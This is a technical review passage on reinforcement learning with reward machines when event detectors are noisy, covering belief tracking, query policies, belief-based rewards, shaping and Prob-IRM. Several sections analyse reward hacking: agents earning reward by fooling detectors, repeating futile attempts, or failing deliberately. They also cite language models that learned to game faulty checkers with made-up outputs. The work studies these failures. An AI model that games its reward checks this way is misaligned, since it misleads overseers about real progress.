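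The detector's quality had little effect on the speed of learning because the map needs only about 500 updates, while the policy needs tens of thousands of steps. In OfficeWorld, half the runs succeeded after 776,000 steps whether the detector was perfect or always wrong. Ordinary Q-learning and a deep network that received the last 200 labels failed on the same task. However, both used random labels without updating them, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the reward machine.

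These conditions were ideal for a map because the simulator drew each reading independently, using exactly the error rates that the agent had. If a detector repeated its mistakes, the map would assign a probability near 1 to something false, and more exploration would increase the error.

### A separate policy for querying the detector

An agent can also reduce errors by choosing when to use its detector. Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions*, train two policies with PPO. After the action policy moves the agent, the query policy determines whether the agent consults the detector.

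Instead of a map, they keep a belief that gives a probability to each LTL formula that could describe the remaining task. The belief follows the same update as IBU. Suppose the task is "go to a and then b, or go to c and then d", and the detector gives a probability of 0.8 to a and 0.2 to c. The belief then gives 0.8 to a formula in which b would finish the task and 0.2 to one in which d would. A graph neural network turns the formulas and their probabilities into an input for both policies.

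The belief changes only when the agent queries, because the update otherwise assumes that nothing happened. This prevents false progress from building up while the agent crosses empty areas, but it also leaves the belief unchanged when an event occurs without a query.

The main test uses a 7-by-7 grid. In one cell, either event a or event b happens, and each requires a different next step. The agent can avoid this cell by taking another branch of the task. The detector identifies the event with 95% reliability in half of the episodes and gives both events a probability of 0.5 in the rest. The reward for success is 1.4 through the uncertain branch and 1 through the safe branch.

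| Strategy | Reliable detector | Uninformative detector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe branch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take the uncertain branch | 0.95 × 1.4 = 1.33 | 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.70 | 1.015 |
| Query first, then choose | 1.33 | 1 | 1.165 |

The best strategy thus depends on using the detector's confidence. To test the query policy, Hatanaka and colleagues also made every query on an empty cell end the episode in failure with probability 0.1. The results are averages over 15 training runs:

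| Agent | Return | Chose the right branch | Return on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and separate query policy | 1.13 | 95% | 1.07 |
| Most likely event only | 0.99 | 49% | 0.96 |
| Belief, queries at every step | 0.99 | 65% | 0.91 |
| Belief, querying is one of the ordinary actions | 1.01 | 50% | 0.68 |

The agent with a query policy came close to the theoretical value of 1.165. The agent that had to query at every step learned to walk almost entirely over cells with events. It entered an empty cell only 0.7 times per episode, compared with 9.3 times for the agent that could choose when to query. The method also reacted best to the detector's confidence in a simulated pipe inspection, where a robot arm with a camera had to act on whether a meter reading was normal.

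The penalty for unnecessary queries was artificial, and the detector was perfect everywhere except in the uncertain cell. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to avoid penalized queries, but it does not measure how much a query policy would help against ordinary false positives. Training also requires the true labels to compute the reward.

Like IBU, the belief update handles repeated readings poorly. If the agent queries the uninformative detector twice in the uncertain cell, the update assigns probability 0.5 to a and b both having happened, although only one of them can happen in an episode. A query policy may learn not to query twice, but a map would treat the second answer as evidence about the same fact.

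### Large, continuous and changing environments

A robot that explores while carrying out a task risks breaking the task's rules. Hashimoto, Tsumagari and Ushio divide the work between two robots, an approach that *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* also describes. A copter first explores to reduce uncertainty, then a rover carries out the task. The copter can choose its route solely to gather information because flying over a forbidden region doesn't violate the task.

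Maps work best when places stay the same between the agent's visits. Suppose a coffee sensor with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99 has detected nothing in ten readings of a cell, and a coffee machine is then installed there. It takes ten detections to bring the map's probability of coffee there back to its prior of 2/108, and an eleventh to raise it above 0.5. Ghasemi, Bulgur and colleagues list changing environments as future work in *Efficient Data Processing and Trustworthy Decision Making through Structured Task Representation*, and the JPL paper does too.

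For continuous spaces, the JPL paper proposes replacing the Q-tables with neural networks and grouping all points where the same propositions hold into one region, which makes the map finite again. But the agent would need to know the labels to draw these regions, and it is still trying to learn them. The paper contains no experiment on this extension. Parac and colleagues handle continuous spaces, but they keep a belief over machine states rather than a map. A map of fixed places would not help in WaterWorld, where the balls move.

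Other work decides what to observe without a table of places. Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin (2019), in *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications*, plan directly over beliefs and add actions that raise the robot's confidence when the task requires it. *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) uses gradient ascent to train one policy for both acting and sensing. The policy can also be trained to learn hidden facts that the task does not depend on. The method guarantees only a local optimum.

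*Active Semantic Perception* (2025) has a robot explore a building by using a large language model to propose plausible contents for unobserved rooms, based on the rooms and objects already found, and choosing its next viewpoint accordingly. This could replace the assumption that map entries are independent, since a kitchen makes a coffee machine nearby more likely. The planner in *An Efficient Beam Search Algorithm for Active Perception in Mobile Robotics* (2026) ignores what the objects are and leaves tasks such as finding a named object to future work. Overlapping views are a problem even for this planner, because tracking exactly which parts of a space the robot would see twice is too slow for real-time planning.

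## Rewards computed from uncertain progress

A belief about progress can guide the agent's actions. It can also be used to compute the reward if nobody is available to judge whether the agent has finished its task. The second use is riskier because the agent is rewarded for anything that raises the belief, including the detector's mistakes.

### True reward and detector-based reward

Li and colleagues train their agents on the true reward, which the reward machine computes from the true labels, so detector errors can't change the reward an agent receives. Training can therefore correct the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't always. In Kitchen, for example, the IBU agent kept waiting outside even though the lack of reward there was evidence that waiting was useless.

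Li and colleagues suggest training without the true reward as future work. The alternative is a detector-based reward, which a program computes from the detections or the belief. Suppose the Gold Mining robot's reward at the depot equals its belief that it has gold. It then receives 0.6 for every trip from the pyrite cell marked 0.6, although the true reward is 0. The robot does not discover the mistake with more training, because its reward depends on the same detector that caused the mistake.

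### The expected reward under a belief

If the agent knew the previous machine state u and the label σ, it could look up the reward δ_r(u, σ). Parac and colleagues replace this with an average over everything the agent considers possible:

r̃_t = Σ_u Σ_σ ũ_{t−1}(u) P(σ) δ_r(u, σ)

The formula becomes much simpler if the machine pays 1 for success, −1 for a failure that ends the task, and 0 otherwise. The average is then the probability that the machine enters the success state u_A at this step, minus the probability that it enters the failure state u_R. The machine never leaves u_A, so under IBU the new belief in u_A is the old belief plus the probability of entering now. The probability of entering is therefore the change in belief. The same holds for u_R, which gives

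r̃_t = [ũ_t(u_A) − ũ_{t−1}(u_A)] − [ũ_t(u_R) − ũ_{t−1}(u_R)]

Without discounting, the intermediate beliefs cancel over an episode, so the agent's total reward is its final belief in success minus its final belief in failure, apart from the small values these beliefs have at the start. In the coffee task with noisy coffee and office sensors, detecting coffee and the office once each raises the belief in u_A to 0.31, so the agent earns 0.31. The true reward is 1 if the agent brought coffee to the office and 0 otherwise.

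Rewards computed from the belief differ from the true rewards in almost every episode, but they are equal in expectation if the belief always equals the correct probability Pr(u_t | h_t). The belief's average over all histories is then the true probability of having succeeded by step t, so the expected computed reward at each step equals the expected true reward. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under both kinds of reward, with any discount factor, and the best policy is the same. An agent can gain from false progress only where the belief is wrong.

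### Counting what the machine has already paid

The simple form covers only tasks that give reward at the end. A reward machine can also reward intermediate steps or give reward repeatedly, as in a GeoGrid task where the agent keeps visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle in turn. The averaging formula can handle such rewards, but it cannot withdraw a reward already given. This is not a problem under IBU, because new detections never change the belief about the past. But if a tracker can revise its beliefs about the past, the agent may already have received reward for an event that now looks unlikely.

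*RM-VLM* solves both problems by estimating how much the machine has paid so far. Let G_t be the total reward that the machine has paid by step t when it reads the true labels. For each machine state u, the method stores α_t(u), the expected value of G_t if the machine is now in u, given the detections. These values start at 0. Every way of moving from u to u′ gets a weight w(u, u′) = ũ_{t−1}(u) C[u, u′, σ̃], where C is the transition-emission matrix and σ̃ the detector's latest report. The update is a weighted average:

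α_t(u′) = Σ_u w(u, u′) [α_{t−1}(u) + δ_r(u, u′)] / Σ_u w(u, u′)

Here δ_r(u, u′) is the reward for moving from u to u′. The expected total is the sum of ũ_t(u) α_t(u) over all machine states, and the agent receives the change in this total since the previous step.

Take a robot that delivers coffee again and again. Its machine is in u₀ when it has no coffee and in u₁ when it has some, and each delivery pays 1 and returns the machine to u₀. The robot starts with coffee, visits a place where it has a 0.6 probability of having made a delivery, and then goes to a coffee machine that it recognises with certainty:

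| Event | Belief in u₀ and u₁ | α(u₀) and α(u₁) | Expected total | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with coffee | 0 and 1 | – and 0 | 0 | – |
| Possible delivery | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Certain visit to a coffee machine | 0 and 1 | – and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The belief is the same in the first and last rows, so it can't show whether the robot has delivered anything. The α values keep that information. Suppose the robot looks at its tray after the possible delivery, instead of going for more coffee, and sees what is probably the same cup. If the belief in u₁ rises to 0.9, the expected total falls to 0.1 and the robot receives −0.5.

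When the belief is certain at every step, this rule gives exactly the machine's ordinary reward. Neither formula can correct a wrong belief, so each computes the reward from whatever belief it is given.

### Earning reward without making progress

Suppose a task succeeds if an event happens at one place, and the agent gives this a 0.3 probability. Whether the event can happen there is fixed, so trying again doesn't help. IBU still counts each attempt as a new chance, so the first five attempts earn 0.30, 0.21, 0.147, 0.103 and 0.072. These rewards total 0.83, while the probability that the task is done stays at 0.3. A single attempt at another place with a 0.8 probability of success earns only 0.8, so detector-based reward is higher for the worse choice.

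In Kitchen, an agent rewarded according to its IBU belief could wait outside for ten steps, leave the house and earn about 0.95 without doing any chores.

Under naive tracking, an agent can gain reward from detection errors even when they are random and independent. In a one-stage task with a false-positive rate of 0.01 per step and a limit of 100 steps, an agent that only waits has a 63% chance of a false detection that marks the task as complete, so its expected reward is 0.63. If each move carries a penalty of 0.02, an agent that does the task properly in 30 moves has an expected reward of about 0.48, even allowing for false detections that end the task early.

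A tracker that recognises repeated evidence removes the five-attempt exploit. With first-visit updating, or with a well-trained TDM network, the first attempt earns 0.3 and the other four earn nothing. The remaining exploits come from errors that this correction doesn't cover:

- The probability for a single place may be wrong, as it is for the pyrite cell marked 0.6.
- Different places may share an error, as the two pyrite cells do. First-visit updating treats them as separate chances, so digging once in each earns 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72.
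- The agent may find a view that fools the detector. In the drawer example, eight false reports from one viewpoint raised the belief of the *RM-VLM* filter to 0.96 with the drawer closed. If opening the drawer pays 1, the robot earns 0.96 for looking at it from there.

Taking back reward limits the third exploit only if the agent later sees contradicting evidence, which it can avoid by staying where it is until the episode ends. Even if the filter takes back the full 0.96 after 50 steps, the agent still gains because of discounting. With γ = 0.99, the deduction counts for only 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605 times as much as the original reward, so the agent's net discounted gain is 0.96 × (1 − 0.605) = 0.38.

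When success ends the episode, an agent can also earn more by failing than by succeeding. In the coffee task of Parac and colleagues, an agent that really has coffee gets one office detection before the episode ends and earns 0.31. For an agent whose coffee detection was false, the episode continues, and two more visits to the office raise its earnings to 0.56.

### Shaping over beliefs

Rewards that arrive only at the end of a task make learning slow. Potential-based shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, using a potential function Φ that gives a higher value to states closer to the goal. Parac and colleagues extend this to beliefs by taking the average potential:

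Φ̃(ũ) = Σ_u ũ(u) Φ(u)

shaping reward = γΦ̃(ũ_{t+1}) − Φ̃(ũ_t)

They set Φ(u) to the number of machine states minus the number of transitions on the shortest path from u to u_A. The coffee machine has four states, counting success and failure, so Φ(u_A) = 4. Both u₀ and u₁ have a potential of 3, because a label containing coffee and office would take the machine from u₀ straight to success. Suppose the agent is certain the machine is in u₀, and then gives u₁ and u_A a probability of 0.5 each. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is 0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4) − 3 = 0.15.

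With this machine, the shaping gives no extra reward for fetching coffee. Moving from u₀ to u₁ earns 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, the same as staying in u₀. Without the direct transition to success, u₀ would have a lower potential than u₁, and the agent would earn more for getting coffee than for wandering around.

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if its total contribution is the same whatever the agent does. Adding up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of T steps cancels all the intermediate potentials and leaves

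γ^T Φ̃(ũ_T) − Φ̃(ũ_0)

The second term is fixed before the agent acts. The first is harmless if the potential is set to 0 when the episode ends. The calculation holds for any belief, even a badly wrong one. An agent can raise its potential by digging five times in the same cell, but it loses the entire gain when the episode ends.

The published values do not meet this condition, because the potential is 4 at success and 3 when an agent runs out of time in u₀ or u₁. With γ = 0.99, an agent that succeeds after 20 steps keeps 4 × 0.99²⁰ = 3.27, about four times the discounted reward for success. An agent that runs out of time after 500 steps keeps 0.02. This difference only strengthens the agent's existing incentive to succeed.

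Failure is more troublesome because its potential is −∞ in theory and a large negative number in practice. If the programmer treats the distance from failure to success as 100, then Φ(u_R) = 4 − 100 = −96. If we ignore discounting during a short attempt, success brings 1 + 4 = 5, failure brings −1 − 96 = −97, and waiting for the time limit brings almost nothing. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its probability of success exceeds 0.95, compared with 0.5 without shaping. A false belief of 0.01 in failure also lowers the potential by about 1, which is as much as the reward for success.

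*RM-VLM* gives terminal machine states a value of 0, which meets the condition if the agent reaches one with certainty. If the agent has only a belief over the states, some potential can remain when the episode ends. For example, with a belief of 0.6 in success and 0.4 in a state with a value of 0.9, the average potential is 0.36. A program can avoid this by setting the potential to 0 at the last step whatever the belief. It should also do this when the episode ends because time runs out or because the belief in the terminal states is high.

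Parac and colleagues found that shaping made agents learn the coffee task faster and reach slightly higher returns. *RM-VLM* reports a similar speedup in GeoGrid from shaping based on the reward machine alone. *RM-VLM* also tests a finer potential, in which a vision-language model estimates how close the agent is to the next transition. On a task with a fixed order of visits, this potential sped up early learning, but errors in the estimates sometimes reduced final performance. This can happen despite a guarantee about the best policy, because an agent may not find that policy in limited training time.

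### Why the guarantee does not cover the main reward

The main reward for success is also a difference between successive beliefs, so it has the form of a shaping reward whose potential is the belief in u_A. A shaping program should set the potential to 0 at the end, but here the program leaves it unchanged, and the final value is the agent's entire return. Five attempts at the 0.3 place therefore still earn 0.83. If the program set the final value to 0, the main reward would cancel out over the episode.

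To avoid rewarding false progress, something other than the belief therefore has to judge the result. One correct judgement at the end of each episode would be enough for tasks whose reward depends only on success or failure. The belief could then provide shaping rewards during the episode without giving the agent a reason to inflate it. Parac and colleagues already assume that the agent learns at the end whether it succeeded, and they use this information to learn the reward machine, but their algorithm still computes the policy's rewards from the belief.

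### What happens when agents learn from faulty rewards

Experiments outside reward machines have long suggested that false positives do more damage than false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) describes a test in which some of the rewards given to an agent learning to reach goals were randomly changed. The agent's performance fell sharply as false positives increased, but it tolerated false negatives much better. This may be partly because success is rare. If an agent reaches its goal on one step in a hundred, a false-positive rate of 5% produces about five false rewards for every real one.

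*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied rewards that vision-language models computed from the similarity between an agent's behaviour and a written instruction. Agents trained on these rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. The models gave high scores to incomplete tasks and to steps in the wrong order. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents settled on the easiest actions that earned reward, such as moving in a certain direction. A reward machine prevents errors about order by construction if the labels are right, but it can't prevent a single step from being mislabelled.

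Recent work on language models shows why an average error rate is a poor measure of this risk. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers and added errors to the program that checked the answers. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. This is expected when each answer is checked once. If the checker accepts correct answers with probability TPR and wrong ones with probability FPR, a model that is right with probability p earns an average reward of FPR + (TPR − FPR)p. A more accurate model therefore earns more as long as TPR is larger than FPR.

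Systematic false positives had very different effects. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code with made-up results, and their true accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", they mostly kept reasoning correctly and levelled off below their best performance. Egashira and colleagues also found that one error pattern caused a collapse while a similar pattern with a higher error rate did not. These experiments contained no reward machines, but an event detector with a low error rate on recorded data could likewise fail badly once an agent learns what triggers it.

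A stricter threshold reduces false positives but can miss real successes. In *VLAW* (2026), a method for training robot policies, a vision-language model judged whether a robot's attempts succeeded from videos. It answered "yes" too often, so the researchers accepted a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 attempts they labelled by hand. But too high a threshold can remove every reward. When Parac and colleagues used sensors whose detections were correct with probability 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but one of 0.9 rejected every detection and made it impossible to learn a reward machine.

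Splitting a task into events makes progress easier for the vision-language model to judge. In *RM-VLM*, agents rewarded by a model that judged the whole task succeeded in 14% of episodes on a GeoGrid task that required visits in a fixed order, compared with 100% for agents with a reward machine. The researchers also tested how well a model could estimate progress on "reach a triangle, then a circle" by correlating its estimates with the true order of the images. The correlation was 0.54 for the task as a whole and 0.99 when they first used the model's labels to split each episode at the triangle.

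Other methods also compute rewards from detected subgoals. Ground-Compose-Reinforce rewards transitions between machine states, and its full version also rewards progress towards the next transition. *RM-VLM* cites a 2025 method by Zhao, Yuan and colleagues that tracks completed subgoals with a Bayesian filter, which can keep one odd image from triggering a reward.

These comparisons provide little evidence about whether agents with reward machines learn to exploit their detectors. In the GeoGrid test of Ground-Compose-Reinforce, the detectors were nearly perfect, so there were almost no errors to exploit. The main *RM-VLM* agents could learn from false rewards in their recordings, but they could not search for new views that would earn reward by fooling the detector.

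Parac and colleagues ran the closest test with trained classifiers, because their agents learned by acting and received rewards based on beliefs that contained repeated mistakes. The agents performed poorly, perhaps because they learned to collect false rewards, or perhaps only because they misjudged their progress. Training a second group with the same classifiers but true rewards would distinguish these explanations.

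## Learning the reward machine itself from noisy labels

An agent needs a reward machine to track its progress. In most experiments with noisy detectors, researchers wrote the machine by hand, but an agent can also learn it from its own episodes. Detector errors then corrupt both the examples from which the agent learns the machine and the labels that the machine later takes as input.

### Finding the smallest machine that fits

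ISA, the learner that takes every label as correct, comes from *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) by Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues. The agent records each episode as a trace, which is the episode's sequence of labels with empty labels and immediate repetitions removed. A goal trace ends in success, a dead-end trace ends in a failure that the agent cannot undo, and an incomplete trace ends in neither. A machine fits a goal trace if it finishes reading the trace in the success state u_A, a dead-end trace if it finishes in the failure state u_R, and an incomplete trace if it finishes in any other state.

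In the coffee task, four short traces are enough to show why the machine needs a memory:

| Trace | Class |
|---|---|
| {office} | incomplete |
| {coffee} | incomplete |
| {coffee}, {office} | goal |
| {decoration} | dead end |

Reaching the office brings success only after coffee, so the machine must be in a different state after coffee than at the start. The smallest machine that fits has the states u₀, u₁, u_A and u_R, like the handwritten one.

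ISA finds the machine using ILASP, a program that searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. In *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, ILASP looks for the smallest set of transitions that covers the traces. The search starts with few machine states and adds one whenever no machine of the current size fits. A smaller machine is more likely to hold in new episodes, because a large enough one could memorise every trace. The agent keeps its machine until an episode contradicts it, then adds that episode's trace to the examples and learns a new machine. With correct labels, ISA provably arrives at a correct machine after finitely many steps.

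One wrong label can make this procedure learn the wrong machine. Suppose the coffee detector fires by mistake, and the agent then visits place A and the office without success. The trace {coffee}, {A}, {office} now counts as incomplete. The smallest machine that fits this trace and the other four has an arrow from u₁ back to u₀ for A, as if visiting A spilled the coffee, so an agent using it avoids A unnecessarily.

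If the agent later does carry coffee past A to the office, the same sequence appears as a goal trace. No deterministic machine can both accept and not accept the same sequence, so ISA has no solution. A missed detection can cause this contradiction more directly. If the detector misses the coffee on a successful delivery, {office} becomes both a goal trace and an incomplete trace.

### Random rewards and random transitions

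Two other kinds of randomness also make an ordinary learner fail, and researchers have built separate methods for them:

| What is random | Example | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | the coffee detector fires in an empty cell | wrong labels, correct outcome |
| Rewards | the market price of gold varies | correct labels, varying payment |
| Transitions of the machine | one coffee in ten is too weak and the office rejects it | correct labels, varying outcome |

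*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) deals with random rewards. In its Mining task, the agent has to fetch equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to a market, while avoiding traps. The ore's purity and price vary, so the same labels can yield a reward of 0.95 in one episode and 1 in the next. A stochastic reward machine has ordinary transitions, but each transition has its own reward distribution.

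The learning algorithm SRMI assumes that no reward differs from its mean by more than a known bound ε. Suppose ε = 0.1 and one transition has produced rewards of 0.95 and 1.08. Any mean between 0.98 and 1.05 is compatible with both. If the transition's next reward is 1.12, the algorithm only has to narrow the range to 1.02–1.05. If the next reward is 0, no mean fits, and the algorithm searches for a machine with a different structure. SRMI converges to an optimal policy in the limit, provided noise cannot completely hide the difference between two rewards.

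Corazza and colleagues compared SRMI with JIRP, a learner for exact rewards, and with a method that replays each contradictory episode and averages the rewards. On Mining, SRMI learned fastest, while JIRP built larger and larger machines to explain the noise until it ran out of time. In Harvest, a farming task, the averaging method stalled because it needed five samples of the same episode, and the agent seldom sees an exact repetition.

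SRMI's tolerance for noise does not extend to wrong labels. When a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, a false coffee detection changes the expected reward by 1. To tolerate that error, ε would have to be 0.5, and a one-state machine with a mean reward of 0.5 would then fit every possible episode.

*Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) covers random transitions. Dohmen, Topper and colleagues published a later version in 2022. In their coffee task, the coffee machine has a 10% chance of producing weak coffee, which earns no reward at the office. A probabilistic reward machine represents this by moving to one of two states when it reads "coffee", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

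Velasquez and colleagues learn such a machine by adapting L*, an algorithm that identifies an automaton from its responses to chosen sequences. The agent has to act out each sequence because it cannot look up the response. A temporary reward machine trains it to produce the requested labels in order, and the agent counts the rewards that follow. The algorithm treats two histories as the same machine state unless their reward frequencies differ by more than chance would explain.

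*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) gives everyday reasons for random transitions, such as a key that needs several turns or a card that needs several swipes. The paper bounds how much reward an agent loses while it learns the transition probabilities. Its agent always observes the machine state, which an agent with a faulty detector cannot do.

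If a reward machine models false detections as random transitions, its transition probabilities depend on the policy. If 65% of coffee detections are real, a machine that reads detections would move to "has coffee" with probability 0.65, but the share of real detections rises to 96% for an agent that walks straight to the coffee machine. A machine learned from early episodes would therefore have the wrong probabilities once the policy improved.

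### Turning probabilities into examples

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, the first method to account for label noise directly when learning the machine. Parać and colleagues extended it in 2026 to neural-network policies and continuous environments. The learned machine is an ordinary deterministic one, and the label probabilities affect which examples ILASP receives and how much each counts.

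The agent records a noisy trace, which lists the probability of every proposition at every step. ILASP needs definite labels, so Prob-IRM turns each noisy trace into ten ordinary ones. At every step, it makes each proposition true or false at random with the recorded probability. Take a successful episode with these probabilities:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
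| Office | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

After empty and repeated labels are removed, about 86% of the samples are {coffee}, {office}. Most of the others contain only {coffee}, because the sampling missed the office. Parać and colleagues also considered keeping only the most likely trace and weighting it according to its overall probability. They found this too restrictive because the learner would never receive the alternatives.

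Sampling each step separately makes the same independence assumption as IBU. If the agent stands still while its coffee sensor repeats one false detection three times, each with a probability of 0.651, then 96% of the samples contain coffee at least once, even though all three detections may come from a single mistake.

Prob-IRM also uses the beginnings of goal and dead-end traces as incomplete traces, so the learner can tell from a successful delivery that {coffee} alone is not enough. It generates further examples from the current machine by listing every path to success or failure and every way of leaving out steps. For the path "coffee, then office", this gives the goal trace {coffee}, {office} and two incomplete traces, one with only {coffee} and one with only {office}.

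These generated traces preserve examples of valid routes that become rare in the agent's data once it is trained and repeats one efficient route. Without them, the learner could treat those rare routes as noise. Learners for clean labels don't have this problem because they must fit every trace, however rare. The generated traces made learning substantially faster at the highest noise level on a task that requires touching red, green, blue and cyan balls in order.

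### Weighing fit against size

Many samples are wrong, so the learner has to be able to ignore some of them. Prob-IRM gives each distinct trace a weight, which is the price of a machine that does not fit it:

weight = (k_sampled + 0.25 k_machine) / n_class

Here k_sampled is how often the trace occurs among the samples, k_machine is how often it occurs among the traces from the current machine, and n_class is the number of examples in its class. In a class of 100 examples, a trace that occurs 40 times in the samples and 8 times among the machine's traces has a weight of 0.42, while a trace that occurs once in the samples has a weight of 0.01.

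Dividing the weights by class size keeps common outcomes from outweighing rare ones. An agent that acts at random breaks many decorations and seldom delivers coffee, and without this correction, the first machines that ILASP learned described only ways to fail the task. Prob-IRM then scales the weights to a fixed total, 3,200 in the main experiments, and discards examples with a weight below 2.

ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest score:

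score = size of the machine + total weight of the traces it does not fit

In one test, each arrow added 2 to the machine's size and each proposition in its formula added 1. An arrow with the formula "coffee and not office and not decoration" therefore adds 5, and ILASP includes it only if it lets the machine fit traces with a combined weight above 5. With a total weight of only 100 or 200, the learned machines were too simple to solve the coffee-and-mail task reliably. Higher totals gave better but more variable results.

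Prob-IRM lets ILASP use up to ten states from the start and relies on the score to keep the machine small. It can't start small and add states, as ISA does, because when the learner may ignore examples, even the smallest machine counts as a solution and the search would stop there.

### Deciding when to learn again

With noisy labels, a single episode cannot prove the current machine wrong. Prob-IRM instead compares the belief at the end of each episode with the known outcome. It reduces the belief to the probabilities of success, failure and neither, and computes the cross-entropy, which here is simply

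error = −ln(probability that the belief gave to the actual outcome)

If the agent succeeds, the error is 0.11 when its belief in success is 0.9 and 1.17 when that belief is 0.31. ILASP learns a new machine when the average error since the last change exceeds 0.6. An agent that assigned the actual outcome a probability of 0.55 every time would have an average error of about 0.6.

The first machine never leaves its starting state, so it assigns success a probability of 0, and the error becomes very large the first time the agent succeeds by chance. Whenever the machine changes, the agent also starts a new policy, because the old one relied on machine states that may no longer exist.

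The error can be high even when the machine is correct. In the worked coffee example, a real delivery raises the correct machine's belief in success only to 0.31, so several such episodes could trigger relearning. Prob-IRM therefore waits for a minimum number of episodes between changes and adopts a new machine only if its ILASP score is better than the old one's. On the coffee-and-mail task, thresholds from 0 to 2 led to similar performance, so these safeguards seem to matter more than the exact threshold.

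### Results in OfficeWorld and WaterWorld

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three OfficeWorld tasks, using five sets of ten random maps, and on three WaterWorld tasks with twelve moving balls in six colours. Only the sensors for the first required events were noisy, with a sensor confidence (the probability that a detection is real) of 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. They compared Prob-IRM with ISA, with a policy that used a recurrent network instead of a reward machine, and with an agent that used a correct handcrafted machine and the same belief update.

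| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | solves it at every level | solves it only at 1.0 | never solves it consistently |
| Coffee and mail | solves it at every level | solves it only at 1.0 | fails |
| A, B, C, D in order | solves it at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | solves it only at 1.0 | fails |
| Red, green, blue in order | solves it at every level | does well only at 1.0 | learns much more slowly |
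| Red before green, blue at any time | solves it at every level | does well only at 1.0 | solves it, but more slowly |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | solves it at every level | fails even at 1.0 | makes no progress |

Prob-IRM usually matched the handcrafted machine's final performance, though it often took longer because it had to find a machine first. Its weaker result on the A-to-D task at 0.8 came from one particularly difficult set of maps. ISA failed on the four-colour task because of the new training setup, not noise. The setup collected many contradictory traces before each attempt to learn a machine, and the resulting problem was too large for ILASP to solve in time.

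The comparison with the recurrent policy is slightly uneven, because the agents with reward machines received shaping rewards and the recurrent agent did not. On the coffee task, this probably made little difference to the final result, because shaping mainly sped up learning there.

The 2024 version of Prob-IRM, which stored its estimates in tables, was less stable. It changed machines more often as noise increased, and performance dropped after each change because the agent discarded its policy. When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, with a confidence of 0.5, training did not finish within 24 hours. Parać and colleagues put the practical limit at a confidence of about 0.75. In the 2026 version, the agent collects more episodes before it learns a machine, and on the coffee task the first machine was always good enough to keep.

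### Longer tasks and other detectors

Longer sequences make the machine harder to learn, which helps explain why performance at a confidence of 0.8 fell with four places and collapsed with five. Suppose the agent completes the sequence and each required detection has a probability of 0.8 of surviving the sampling:

| Places in the sequence | Samples with every place | Samples with exactly one place missing |
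|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 38% |
| 4 | 41% | 41% |
| 5 | 33% | 41% |

With five places, traces that lack one step outnumber the complete ones. The complete sequence is still the most common because the incomplete traces are spread over five different sequences, but each of those sequences is evidence for a shortcut in the machine.

Parac and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a cut-off on the coffee task, with sensor confidence at 0.8. A cut-off of 0.7 worked well, while one of 0.9 rejected every detection. All three sensors were noisy, and about a fifth of the detections accepted at 0.7 should still have been false. The good result despite these errors suggests that, on this short task, much of Prob-IRM's advantage over ISA comes from the freedom to ignore bad examples and less from the probabilities themselves.

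When the sensors were trained linear classifiers, Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handcrafted machine, which also led to suboptimal performance. The coffee classifier had an average F1 score of 0.94, but the office classifier reached only 0.72. Since performance was suboptimal even with a correct machine, most of the loss must have come from tracking the machine's state or from the rewards computed from the belief, not from errors in the learned machine.

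Learning the machine takes little time unless the task is long and the labels are noisy. The table gives ILASP's share of the total training time:

| Task | Average at 1.0 | Average at 0.9 | Average at 0.8 | Maximum at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Coffee and mail | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| A, B, C, D in order | 0.2% | 1.8% | 27% | 75% |
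| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | 3.9% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 31% |

Noise increases the number of distinct traces, and the examples accumulate during training. ILASP also guarantees the best possible score, which it finds by gradually raising a limit until some machine meets it. This takes many steps if even the best machine leaves many traces unexplained.

### How a learned machine beat the correct one

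Parac and colleagues found that when all three sensors were noisy, agents did better on the coffee task with learned machines than with the handcrafted one, even though the handcrafted machine describes the task exactly. The learned machines did better because false progress built up more slowly in them.

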